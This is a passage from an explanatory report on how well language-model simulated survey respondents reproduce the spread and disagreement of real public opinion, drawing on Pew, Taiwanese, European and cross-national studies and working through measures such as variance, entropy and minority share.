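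The three models also had identical scores on the other measures for that question, with a precision of 0.883 and an F1-score of 0.911. Precision is the share of a model's answers of a given kind that are correct, and F1 combines precision with the share of the real answers that the model found. The benchmark's figures appear to average both over the answer options, weighted by how many people chose each one. If every simulated respondent gives the same answer, and a share s of real people gave it too, then

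accuracy = s, precision = s², F1 = 2s² / (1 + s).

When s is 0.94, these formulas give 0.94, 0.88 and 0.91, in line with the published scores. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on trust in Congress fit the same formulas when s is 0.893. So the models' best results probably came from giving the same answer for all 1,482 simulated Chileans.

A gauge of division would still have classified trust in parties correctly, because Chileans agree about their parties. But a high score on such a lopsided question can't show that a model can reproduce disagreement, since a simulation in which every respondent gives the same answer would score just as well.

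The results were much weaker on questions with more varied answers. In a preliminary test of 13 models, accuracy on a question about the state of the country's economy ranged from 0.44 to 0.55. Telling the models about a respondent's ideology and interest in politics sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, raising GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 0.53 to 0.55 but lowering GPT-4o's from 0.49 to 0.44.

The item closest to a value question asked whether democracy is always preferable, an authoritarian regime can sometimes be preferable, or it makes no difference. GPT-4o mini's F1-score on it was about 18 points lower than on the economy question. González-Bustamante and colleagues conclude that it is still hard to capture the full nuance of public opinion, and they call for more tests that compare whole distributions.

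Ku and colleagues set a harder task using Taiwan's Election and Democratization Study, a telephone survey of 1,206 people after the January 2024 elections. They gave each model five demographic facts about a respondent and that person's answers to 28 questions, and asked it to predict the person's answers to 14 others. The table compares three language models with conventional statistical methods. Logistic regression and random forests (which combine many decision trees) are supervised methods, meaning that they were trained on data from about 960 respondents, including their answers to the target questions. The last column shows the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the real answers, so a value below 1 means that the predictions vary less than the real answers.

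| Method | Exact answers correct | Predicted spread / human spread |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common answer | 46.6% | 0 |
| Logistic regression, demographics only | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Random forest, demographics and 28 answers | 58.3% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss (120B) | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Gemma3 (27B) | 47.6% | 0.67 |

The best language model came within about 6 points of the random forest without training on any of these respondents, but it was only 5.5 points better than always guessing the most common answer. Demographic facts alone hardly helped the regression, so a gauge whose personas consist of little more than age, sex and education may predict answers poorly.

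The language models' prompts included the distribution of answers in the population, which was meant to give them realistic starting points. A gauge would not have that information. In this study, "unseen" means only that the models had not seen a respondent's own answers to the target questions. Pollsters had already asked those questions, so the study did not test whether models can predict opinion on something nobody has ever polled.

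### Reproducing the spread

The results in the last column of the table are the most relevant to gauging how divided the public is, and few of the other studies measured anything similar. All the methods in the Taiwanese study produced answers that were too uniform on average. Qwen3.5's ratio of 0.84, when squared, shows that it kept about 71 percent of the human variance, compared with about 52 percent for the random forest and about 45 percent for Gemma3.

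The random forest is not a language model and has had no instruction tuning, so neither can explain its lost variance. Ku and colleagues suggest that part of the loss comes from the task of predicting individuals from limited information. The variance of people's answers has two parts:

total variance = variance between kinds of people + average variance within each kind.

Here a "kind" means a group of people about whom the predictor has the same information. Suppose 100 people of one kind answer a question on a five-point scale, and 60 choose 4 while 40 choose 2. The best guess for each person is 4. A method that always makes the best guess is right 60 percent of the time, but its answers have a variance of 0, while the real ones have a variance of 0.96. It keeps the differences between kinds of people but loses the differences within each kind. Drawing answers at random from the model's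 probabilities, or using those probabilities directly, would preserve both, as long as the probabilities are right.

This favours language models, because it means that some variance compression comes from how researchers ask for an answer, and an operator can change that. Two of the three language models also kept more of the spread than the random forest, despite being less accurate. Ku and colleagues think this could make them preferable where the variety of opinion matters more than individual answers.

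To test whether safety training narrows the answers, they also suppressed each model's tendency to refuse requests and measured the spread again. The ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.90 for gpt-oss but fell from 0.84 to 0.76 for Qwen3.5 and from 0.67 to 0.45 for Gemma3. Accuracy fell or stayed about the same in all three. This change removes only one effect of training, so the test can't show how instruction tuning as a whole affects the spread, but the results don't support the idea that removing safeguards would reliably widen it.

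A gauge is used on one question at a time, and the averages hide large differences between questions. The standard deviation of gpt-oss's answers was only 0.32 times that of the human answers on whether it would be good to have a strong leader who need not bother with parliament or elections. That reduces a variance of 1.10 to about 0.11, which would make a divided public look nearly unanimous. The random forest did even worse on this question, with a ratio of 0.20. But gpt-oss overstated the spread of answers on whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification with China, with a ratio of 1.24.

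No single correction can fix both errors. Dividing all of gpt-oss's standard deviations by its average ratio of 0.85 would raise the standard deviation on the strong-leader question to only about 0.38 of the human figure, and the one on the independence question to 1.46 times the human figure.

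## Do simulated publics disagree as much as real ones?

When Ku and colleagues simulated a Taiwanese survey, their two best language models kept roughly 70 percent of the variance in people's answers. An operator could probably tolerate a loss of that size if it were about the same on every question. In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, released a larger comparison in which nearly all the disagreement disappeared on some questions. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, conclude that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly.

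### Twins of real respondents

The Pew Research Center regularly surveys the American Trends Panel, a nationally representative group of randomly selected adults. The researchers built digital twins of people who had answered one of three surveys between January and April 2026, and asked the twins the same questions using Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. Pew reports 6,700 twins for the January survey, 3,398 for March and 4,981 for April.

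A twin's prompt contained far more than the eight details in GPT-3's backstories. It included the person's income, county, religious attendance and past votes, as well as 71 answers from a 2025 survey on topics such as trust in other people, transgender athletes and cuts to Social Security. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, also wrote an "expert reflection" on each person, describing what a social scientist might infer from the profile. The twin then answered the survey one question at a time, with its earlier answers added to the prompt. The questions and options were in the same order as for its human counterpart.

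Pew chose twins partly to get more varied answers. A model that estimates percentages for a whole group tends to average out the differences between people, but twins with almost the same profile can answer differently, as similar real people might.

The simulated percentages differed from the real ones by an average of 12.4 points, according to the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), and the average for a single survey ranged from 11.2 to 14.7 points. A random sample of 1,000 people is within about 3 points of the true figure 19 times out of 20. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) says newer models may do better, though GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than Opus on the January survey.

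A separate count by the Pew Research Center shows that the twins disagreed too little, which an average error can't show. On 47 percent of the questions, the twins left at least one answer unchosen, while in the human surveys somebody chose every answer to every question. In the simulation, 66 percent of questions had an answer that fewer than 1 percent of twins chose, compared with 1 percent of questions in the human surveys. With a cutoff of 5 percent, the figures were 77 and 27 percent.

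Chance can't explain so many unchosen options. Even if each twin had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing a given answer, the probability that none of the 3,398 twins in the smallest survey chose it would be 0.999³³⁹⁸, or about 3 percent.

When no twin chooses an answer, the effect on a gauge's accuracy depends on how many real people choose it. If only 2 percent do, the gauge loses very little. But on some of Pew's questions, a majority of people chose answers that no twin did.

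### One question through the gauge

One such question was whether the United States or China benefits more from trade between the two countries. Among real adults, 42 percent said China, 24 percent said both benefit equally, 10 percent said the United States and 19 percent were not sure. Among the twins, 98 percent said China.

The minority share is 1 − 0.42, or 58 percent, for the real public and 1 − 0.98, or 2 percent, for the twins. Normalised entropy gives the same picture. If the unexplained 5 percent count as a fifth category, the real answers score

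−(0.42 ln 0.42 + 0.24 ln 0.24 + 0.19 ln 0.19 + 0.10 ln 0.10 + 0.05 ln 0.05) / ln 5 = 0.87.

The twins score between 0.06 and 0.08, depending on how the last 2 percent of them answered. The total variation distance between the twins' answers and the public's is 0.56, so 56 of every 100 twins would have to change their answer for the two distributions to match.

With a threshold of 20 percent for the minority share, a gauge based on real people's answers would escalate this question, while one based on the twins' answers would treat it as settled and give it the same score as theft in the hypothetical example of 200 personas. Excluding the 19 percent who were not sure makes little difference here, because the real minority share is still 39/81, or 48 percent.

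The trade question concerns a fact about two economies rather than a value, but it still tests whether a simulated poll can reproduce a divided distribution of answers, which a gauge must do on any topic. Pew found similar errors in questions about countries' influence. All of the twins said China's influence has been getting stronger, compared with 62 percent of adults, and 92 percent of the twins said Iran's has stayed the same, compared with 33 percent of adults.

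Pew also asked how well certain phrases describe President Donald Trump. These questions are closer to value judgments, because calling someone a good role model requires a standard of conduct. In the table, the four numbers are the percentages who answered "very well", "fairly well", "not too well" and "not at all well". The variance is based on scoring these answers 1 to 4 and excludes people who didn't answer.

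| Phrase | Real adults | Twins | Variance, real adults | Variance, twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good role model | 9, 17, 20, 53 | 0, 9, 42, 49 | 1.04 | 0.42 |
| Keeps his promises | 16, 22, 21, 40 | 5, 48, 44, 3 | 1.25 | 0.41 |
| Stands up for what he believes in | 38, 27, 14, 21 | 39, 61, 0, 0 | 1.33 | 0.24 |

The twins' answers had between about a fifth and two fifths of the variance of the human answers on these items, much less than the average in the Taiwanese study. Pew presumably picked these items because the errors were interesting, so the twins may have done worse on them than on a typical Pew question.

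Whether the gauge misses these disputes depends on how the operator groups the answers. If "very well" and "fairly well" count as yes and the rest as no, 65 percent of adults and 100 percent of twins say Trump stands up for what he believes in, so the real minority of 35 percent is missing among the twins. If all four options are kept separate, the twins have a minority share of 39 percent and the gauge escalates the question, but for a poor reason, since the twins differ only on whether the phrase fits very well or fairly well. On whether Trump keeps his promises, the yes/no grouping makes the twins look more divided than the public, at 53 to 47 compared with 38 to 61.

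An operator who knows that simulated answers vary too little can lower the threshold for calling a question divided. This works only if divided questions still score higher than settled ones. If a real split of 65 to 35 comes out as 100 to 0 in the simulation, the question scores the same as one on which everyone agrees, and no threshold can separate the two.

The narrowing also affected questions that have nothing to do with politics or morals. About 7 percent of adults sleep either four hours or less a night or ten hours or more, but no twin did. Only 1 percent of twins had visited ten or more countries, compared with 13 percent of adults. A developer's caution about controversial topics may well affect answers on race or abortion, but it is unlikely to explain the narrow range of answers about sleep.

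The twins tended to avoid the ends of scales, but they called several of the 13 national issues Pew listed a "very big problem" substantially more often than people did.

### One answer, again and again

Any method that predicts people's answers from limited information loses some variance if it always makes its best guess, as the random forest did in the Taiwanese study. Instruction-tuned language models have a further problem. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that these models tend to repeat one answer when their answers should vary.

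Persona sampling treats each request to the model as a random draw from the answers that people of that description would give. Jang and colleagues first tested this with simple tasks without personas. When they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78 percent of 200 calls. Its coin flips came up heads 85 percent of the time.

They then told the model to answer A with 70 percent probability and B with 30 percent. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. The output depended on which option had the higher probability but not on how high that probability was.

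The model's internal probabilities explain why. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely answers, a 70–30 split should give a gap, ln(p₁/p₂), of about 0.85. Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75, which makes the first answer about 2.5 million times as likely as the second.

Before drawing an answer, the program divides the gap by a setting called temperature, which operators can adjust. Restoring the 70–30 split would take a temperature of 14.75/0.85, or about 17. OpenAI allows a maximum of 2, and at that setting the first answer is still about 1,600 times as likely as the second.

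The same thing happened with survey questions. Jang and colleagues paired 20 questions from Pew's surveys with five personas each and ran every pair 50 times. The model gave the same answer all 50 times for 57 percent of the pairs, and more than 45 times for 80 percent.

A persona described by race, sex, age, education, income and party fits many thousands of people, and they disagree. Giving the same answer 50 times would just be consistent for one real person, but when the model always gives the most common answer among all the people who fit the persona, their disagreement disappears.

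Pew's trade question looks like an example of this. China was the most common answer, at 42 percent. If it was also the most common answer within nearly every kind of person, a poll that returned only each kind's most common answer would put China close to 100 percent, as the twins did. This is an inference, because Jang and colleagues ran their survey tests on GPT-4o and three small open models, not on Opus 4.6. But they also found that five other instruction-tuned models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, each disproportionately often chose one particular number between 1 and 100.

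Repetition can't explain all of Pew's errors. In the questions about countries' influence, 77 percent of twins said Canada has been getting weaker, compared with 23 percent of adults. With four or fewer options, an answer that 23 percent of people choose can't be the most common one. The model's most common answer therefore differed from the public's, and more variation in its answers would have helped only a little.

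### What training does to the spread

Language models vary their answers more before instruction tuning. Jang and colleagues compared three untuned models with their instruction-tuned versions on five artificial tasks, including a fair coin and an even spread over the numbers 1 to 5. After tuning, the average total variation distance between the requested distribution and the models' answers rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5.

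The developers of OLMo-2, a language model, have released every stage of its training, so the researchers could see at which stages the results got worse. The average distance from artificial targets was 0.24 before instruction tuning. It rose to 0.32 after training on example replies, to 0.41 after training on pairs of better and worse replies, and to 0.44 after a last stage that rewards answers a program can check. These figures don't directly measure how closely the model matches survey data.

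Training of this kind may narrow the answers because it rewards replies one at a time. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer A to a question and 40 percent prefer B. A model that always gives A matches a randomly chosen rater's preference 60 percent of the time. A model that gives A and B in the same proportions as the raters does so only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The first model gets more reward, although it represents the raters worse. Jang and colleagues suggest rewarding groups of answers instead, but they have not tried it.

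Further training does not by itself narrow the answers. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on a large amount of additional computer code, without instruction tuning, came slightly closer to the targets than the original, at a distance of 0.17. The researchers also added instruction tuning to Qwen2.5 in steps, by applying increasing fractions of the change that tuning had made to the model's internal numbers. The distance rose from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52 when they increased the change by a quarter. They used the same prompts throughout, so differences in prompting can't explain the rise.

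This is fairly strong evidence that instruction tuning narrows a model's answers, but it has limits. The comparisons used small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters because matched pairs are hard to find at larger sizes. OLMo-2's training stages build on one another, so the results do not show how much harm each would do alone. Even the models without instruction tuning failed on the two least regular targets, so the tuning worsened an existing weakness.

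The Taiwanese study's test of suppressing refusals does not contradict this, because a model that no longer refuses can still favour one answer by a factor of a million.

### Asking for the percentages

A model can usually state a 70–30 split even when its answers, sampled one at a time, don't match it. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out the target distributions as percentages, or to list 20 answers in a single reply, the average distance from the target was 0.03. Sampling one answer at a time had given 0.52, and the best of seven attempts to improve the instructions gave 0.43.

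Describing a distribution of public opinion is harder than restating one given in the prompt, because the model has to supply the percentages itself. Jang and colleagues tried this on 100 questions with five-point scales from OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues compiled from Pew's surveys. The described distributions were an average distance of 0.22 from Pew's results, compared with 0.46 for persona sampling with 100 personas per question.

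When the researchers replaced the personas with descriptions of people who had actually answered each question, the distance from Pew's results was 0.48, not significantly different, so poorly chosen personas did not explain the gap. Described distributions were closer to Pew's results than persona sampling even on the 25 questions where they were least accurate, at 0.34 compared with 0.49. They were also closer when the method was tested on three small open models.

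Jang and colleagues credit an earlier paper by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), which reported that asking a model to describe the distribution of answers worked better on opinion benchmarks than pooling single answers. The Pew Research Center also acknowledges that aggregate estimates are generally more accurate than twins, which it attributes to averaging. It still used twins because it wanted to see which people and questions a simulation gets wrong, and because separate estimates for the whole public and for each group may be inconsistent with each other.

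The described distribution takes one call instead of a hundred and halves the error, but its average total variation distance of 0.22 is still large next to a threshold of 20 percent. On a yes/no question where the public splits 70 to 30, an error of that size would give either 92 to 8, which looks settled, or 48 to 52, which looks like an even split. The distance is the same in both cases, so an operator can't use it to tell whether the described distributions are too narrow or too wide.

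### Varying the prompt

Some uses require a separate answer from each persona, such as finding out which kinds of people disagree. For these, Jang and colleagues propose varying the prompt from call to call while keeping the persona the same. Each call uses one of four orders for the options, one of three phrasings of the question and one of three positions for the persona description, which makes 36 possible combinations. The method requires no extra calls.

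Using the new prompts reduced the average distance from Pew's results from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect, and raising the temperature helped much less. The improvement was largest on questions where the new prompts made the answers vary most.

If nearly all simulated respondents agree and the real ones don't, adding any variation, even pure noise, will bring the two groups closer. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this and looked for signs that the new variation reflected real differences between people. The gap between Democratic and Republican personas correlated with Pew's party gap at 0.57 before the change and 0.68 after it. The simulated gap also ran in the same direction as Pew's on 76 percent of questions, up from 64 percent. Noise that affected all personas alike would have made the parties harder to tell apart.

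That makes a good case that the repair recovers some real disagreement, but the researchers can't explain why changing the order of the options shifts an otherwise fixed answer. The variation comes from the format of the question, which has no obvious connection to why people disagree about euthanasia. An average over 100 questions can't show whether the repair replaces missed disputes with false ones, so an operator would want to check that it leaves answers to a question about theft close to unanimous.

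Neither remedy can add opinions that the model gives no weight to. Jang and colleagues also warn that nobody can verify a described distribution for a new population without human data, and that simulated populations should not replace real surveys where policy is at stake.

### Parties that are too far apart

Simulated publics have mostly been too uniform so far, but they can also exaggerate the differences between groups. The chapter by Smith and colleagues reports that Pew's twins tended to exaggerate them. A separate Pew page on polling says that in many studies AI estimates stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

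Pew's question on whether people approve of President Trump's performance shows both tendencies. According to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), 72 percent of Republicans and 6 percent of Democrats approved in January 2026 (counting people who lean toward each party). Among the twins, the figures were 88 and 7 percent, which widened the party gap from 66 to 81 points. The variance among Republicans fell by about half, from 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.20 to 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.11, because the share who did not approve dropped from 28 to 12 percent.

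The overall score hardly changed. Approval was 37 percent among all adults and 46 percent among the twins, which gives variances of 0.23 and 0.25. A gauge would have correctly escalated the question with either figure. It would have misled only someone who wanted to know how much of the division ran along party lines.

This kind of exaggeration also occurs outside politics. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, simulated the musical tastes of 9,249 Americans with three models and found that the results exaggerated how taste differs by gender and race. Musical taste is not a value question, but a model that overstates differences in taste between men and women might well overstate other differences too.

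One habit, giving each persona's most common answer, can produce both errors. Take two parties of equal size on a yes/no question:

- If 60 percent of one party and 55 percent of the other say yes, every persona says yes. A real minority of 42.5 percent disappears, and so does the gap between the parties.
- If 55 percent of one party and 45 percent of the other say yes, one party's personas all say yes and the other's all say no. The overall split is 50 to 50, which is right, but a gap of 10 points has become a gap of 100.

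The same method can therefore erase party differences on one question and exaggerate them on another, which may be why studies report conflicting results. Jang and colleagues cite work by Boelaert and colleagues in which differences between groups collapsed instead of growing. When Jang and colleagues ran their own test of 50 questions, Democratic and Republican personas differed significantly on only 27 with standard prompts, and on 33 with varied ones.

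On partisan topics, a model that gives each party's most common answer would raise a false alarm only if it got one of those answers wrong. Suppose 95 percent of one party and 70 percent of the other support a measure, and the parties are equally large. The minority share is 17.5 percent, so the question counts as settled at a threshold of 20 percent. The model would report full support, and the gauge would classify the question correctly. But if the model wrongly treated the second party as opposed, for example because its politicians often criticise similar measures, the simulated public would split 50 to 50 and the gauge would classify the question as divided.

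A smaller group can cause a false alarm even when the model gets the group's views roughly right. If a religious community makes up 25 percent of the public, and 60 percent of its members object to a practice that nobody else objects to, the real minority share is 15 percent. If every simulated member objects, the simulated share is 25 percent, and the gauge escalates.

### Which score goes wrong in which direction

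On a scale with several options, the same simulation can understate disagreement according to some measures and overstate it according to others. In an invented example, two parties have 50 members each and answer on a five-point scale. The numbers of members choosing each point, from 1 to 5, are [15, 20, 10, 5, 0] in the first party and [0, 5, 10, 20, 15] in the second. A simulation that returns only each party's most common answer puts the whole first party at 2 and the whole second party at 4.

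| Score | Real public [15, 25, 20, 25, 15] | Simulated public [0, 50, 0, 50, 0] |
|---|---|---|
| Minority share | 75% | 50% |
| Normalised entropy | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Variance | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Gap between party means | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Esteban–Ray (α = 1) | 0.30 | 0.50 |

In the simulation, people within each party no longer differ, so minority share, entropy and variance all fall. The gap between the parties widens slightly. The Esteban–Ray measure of polarization rises by two thirds, because it is higher when members of each group agree with one another.

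On scores that cover the whole public, simulations probably understate disagreement more often than they overstate it. Pew's count of unused answers, most of its examples and the average results from Taiwan all support this. The main risk in using minority share, entropy or variance is therefore missing a real dispute. For the gap between groups and the Esteban–Ray measure, the greater risk on partisan topics is exaggerated disagreement, which leads to false alarms. When all groups lean the same way, even these scores may be too low, because every persona may give the same answer.

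An operator can't correct both kinds of score by stretching the simulated answers. Raising the variance in the example from 1.0 back to 1.7 would require multiplying each answer's distance from the mean by √1.7, or about 1.3. The gap between the parties would then grow from 2.0 to 2.6, even further from the real gap of 1.8.

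## Whose disagreements does the simulation miss?

A simulated poll can miss a dispute by misrepresenting one group, if most of the dissent comes from that group. Suppose a town of 1,000 adults is deciding whether shops may open on Sundays. The 300 churchgoers all object and the other 700 all approve, so the minority share is 30 percent, and a gauge with a threshold of 20 percent escalates the question. A model simulates the 700 perfectly but gives 80 percent of the churchgoers the majority's answer. Only 60 simulated people object, so the minority share falls to 6 percent and the gauge treats the question as settled.

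The simulated minority share is w × d, where w is the churchgoers' share of the population and d is the share of simulated churchgoers who object. If w is 0.3, d must be above two thirds for the gauge to escalate. Adding more churchgoers to the personas can't fix the error, because only 20 percent would object even if every persona were a churchgoer.

Smith and colleagues report that in the Pew Research Center's test of digital twins, 38 percent of American adults accepted face coverings for immigration officers, but only 17 percent of the twins did, because the simulation underestimated how many Republicans accept them. An operator who treats this as a yes/no question and uses a 20 percent threshold would classify it as contested based on the real public's answers, but settled based on the twins' answers. The mix of people doesn't explain the error, because the approach described in Pew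 Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) lets researchers weight the twins to match the population.

### From American groups to whole countries

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made an early large measurement of this kind of skew in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs the 1,498 multiple-choice questions in OpinionQA, drawn from 15 Pew surveys, and recorded the probability each model gave each option. They compared these probabilities with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it.

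Their score uses the Wasserstein distance, W, which is the smallest average movement along the scale that would turn one set of answers into the other. For a question with N options,

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1),

and they averaged this over all questions. If everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale and a model always answers "a fair amount", one step away, the alignment is 2/3. A model that always answers "not at all", three steps away, scores 0. Total variation distance would be 1 in both cases, because it ignores the order of the options.

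When answering without a persona, every model was further from the American public's views than any of the 60 groups was. Most of the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. The table shows how closely two OpenAI models, davinci (not instruction-tuned) and text-davinci-003 (instruction-tuned), aligned with some of the groups.

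| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model was less aligned with all five groups, but the drop was about twice as large for very conservative people as for liberals. The order of the income groups also reversed. Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resemble the workers who rated replies for an earlier OpenAI model, almost none of whom were 65 or older. They caution that this doesn't establish the cause, because OpenAI has not published who rated replies for its later products.

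All nine models poorly represented people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. But the direction of the skew varied by topic. On religion, text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives, so shifting all its answers to the right would make some of them worse.

Santurkar and colleagues also told the models which group to answer as, using 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. They tried three kinds of prompt for each question and kept whichever worked best. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the group's, but generally by a similar amount for every group, so the models still matched some groups better than others.

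Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the comparison to other countries. They compiled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey, and put the questions to a model trained by Anthropic. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's distribution of answers and a country's, so identical distributions score 1. By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

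One survey question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent, but 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of people in Turkey and 83 percent of Russians chose it. Anyone relying on the model's answer would conclude that the question is settled in favour of democracy, when people in the United States and Turkey are divided and a large majority of Russians favour the economy.

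The researchers then asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. This generally brought its answers closer to that country's, but it could replace an American bias with a stereotype. Asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9 percent and "morally acceptable" 0.5 percent. About 31 percent of Russians call it unacceptable and 42 percent acceptable. With a threshold of 20 percent, the gauge would still escalate this question, but the simulation gives almost no weight to the most common Russian opinion.

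### What a country's name contributes

That model is now several generations old, but later tests have found a similar pattern. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) cites work by Tao and colleagues on five GPT models and 107 countries and territories. The models' default answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the models which culture to answer for reduced the errors in most countries but did not remove them.

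Wang's own study used the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries. Wang had two small open models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, answer 42 questions as 685 real respondents from each country. Each respondent's backstory drew on 20 variables, including education, income, political orientation and household size. Wang then added and removed parts of the backstory to see which made the answers more accurate.

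For each question, Wang correlated the 30 simulated country averages with the real ones. When Wang gave Qwen only a respondent's gender, age and birth year, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, the same as giving the country's name alone. Adding political and socioeconomic details to the short backstory lowered the correlation. Naming the wrong country gave slightly worse results than naming none, which suggests that the model was responding to the particular country named.

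Even when the simulation showed disagreement within a country, it barely predicted who held which opinion. The median correlation between a person's simulated and real answers was at most 0.028. A simple regression on five demographic facts reached 0.21, so the backstories contained information that the models didn't use. Qwen's answers had only about a third of the variance of human answers, and when Wang repeated the simulation, 95 percent of the variance within countries was random variation between runs.

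Models of this size are far weaker than the best ones available in 2026, and most of the questions gave them a numerical scale with no description of what its ends meant. When Wang described the ends in words on 22 questions, the median correlation for individuals rose only from 0.010 to 0.079. The larger models in the Taiwanese study, whose prompts included each respondent's answers to 28 other questions, did better.

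Wang also compared the simulation with a method that uses no language model and estimates a country's average answer from the averages of other countries in its region. This method's typical error was 5.6 percent of the length of the scale, compared with 18 percent for Qwen. An operator who needs the average opinion in a country without a poll may therefore do better using polls from nearby countries. Gauging how divided the country is would require the neighbours' full distributions of answers, though, not just their averages.

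### Choosing the public

The contestedness score for the question about democracy and the economy depends on which countries are included. When the United States, Turkey and Russia are pooled with equal weights, 58 percent favor the economy, so the public looks divided, even though Russians largely agree with one another.

The model's default answers are closer to some countries' than to others', so leaving the population out of the prompt doesn't make the gauge neutral. The language of the question is also a poor guide to the population. When Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, the model's answers remained closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. A question in Spanish could come from someone in Spain, Mexico or the United States.

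For a conversation about euthanasia, the user's country may be a reasonable choice of public, since its laws and customs shape the debate the user is likely to face. The country is less clearly the right choice for a hospital's policy on assisted dying. The hospital could consult the whole country, the region it serves, or its own patients and staff, and each group may be divided to a different degree. One reason to consult patients is that they will live under the policy, but the wider public pays for the hospital and elects the people who write the law. The hospital can't determine which of these groups should count by polling them.

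Scoring several publics separately would avoid choosing one, but the simulation would have to be accurate for each group, which is harder than being accurate overall.

### Errors within one country

In Pew's 2026 comparison, Smith and colleagues report an average error of 12.4 points for all adults, but 16.1 points for Republicans and people who lean Republican, and 15.1 points for Black adults.

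An error about a group affects the total in proportion to the group's size. Suppose one group makes up 45 percent of a population and another 12 percent. If the simulation is off by 16 points for the larger group, the total moves by about 7 points. An error of 15 points for the smaller group moves it by less than 2. An estimate for the whole public can therefore be nearly right even when the simulation is badly wrong about a small group. That error matters little if the operator cares only about the overall split, but a great deal if the policy mainly affects that group.

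The simulation's error on Republicans' approval of President Trump had grown by April 2026. According to Pew Research Center, 69 percent of Republicans approved, down from 72 percent in January, while their twins stayed at 88 percent.

The survey company Verasight, which has a commercial interest in the subject, found larger errors in small groups. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes an early test in which simulated totals on common political questions came within four points of the human ones, but errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and could reach 30 for the smallest. Some of the subgroup error may be noise in the human data, because a group of 50 respondents has a margin of error of about 14 points. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports an average error of roughly 15 points for Hispanic and Black respondents, which noise is less likely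 to explain. That error is close to Pew's figure for Black adults.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views, and less accurate on political questions. This is another reason to expect a gauge to miss disputes, because people with strong views may supply much of the dissent on a question, and the twins are less accurate for them.

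### Groups as outsiders describe them

Part of the explanation may be who writes about a group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, point out that online text rarely states its author's identity. The writer of a text that mentions "a blind person" may well be sighted. A model that learns from such text may answer as sighted people imagine a blind person would.

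To test this, they recruited 3,200 people covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some answered as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models, including GPT-4, answered the same open questions under each identity. The researchers represented the meaning or wording of the answers numerically and checked whether each model's answers were closer to the group's own or to the outsiders' imitations. They used six measures of similarity for each model, giving 24 comparisons for each identity on each question.

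One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in American society. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The researchers suggest that White people rarely mention their own race, so much of the text that does mention it may come from others. On two questions where identity was relevant, including one about immigration, the models again resembled outsiders in most comparisons for non-binary people and people with impaired vision, and also for women and Generation Z, but in only 15 of 48 for White people. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, writing as a person with impaired vision, said it could not fully see images of crowds at the border.

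The effect did not appear when the models rated whether messages were offensive, so it seems to depend on the task. The study mainly compared the content of free-text answers, but measuring how divided the public is requires the share of people who choose each option. A model can give an outsider's reasons and still choose the option that a real member of the group would choose.

Wang and colleagues also argue that training flattens groups because it rewards a model for producing the most likely text, but pretraining discourages this kind of flattening when the text reflects the group's real disagreement. The penalty in pretraining is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave the actual next word. If 60 percent of a group's texts say yes and 40 percent say no, the average penalty is 0.67 for a model that gives yes a probability of 60 percent and 1.85 for one that gives it 99 percent.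 Flattening could still come from text that describes the group as uniform, or from instruction tuning, which narrowed the answers in the tests by Jang and colleagues.

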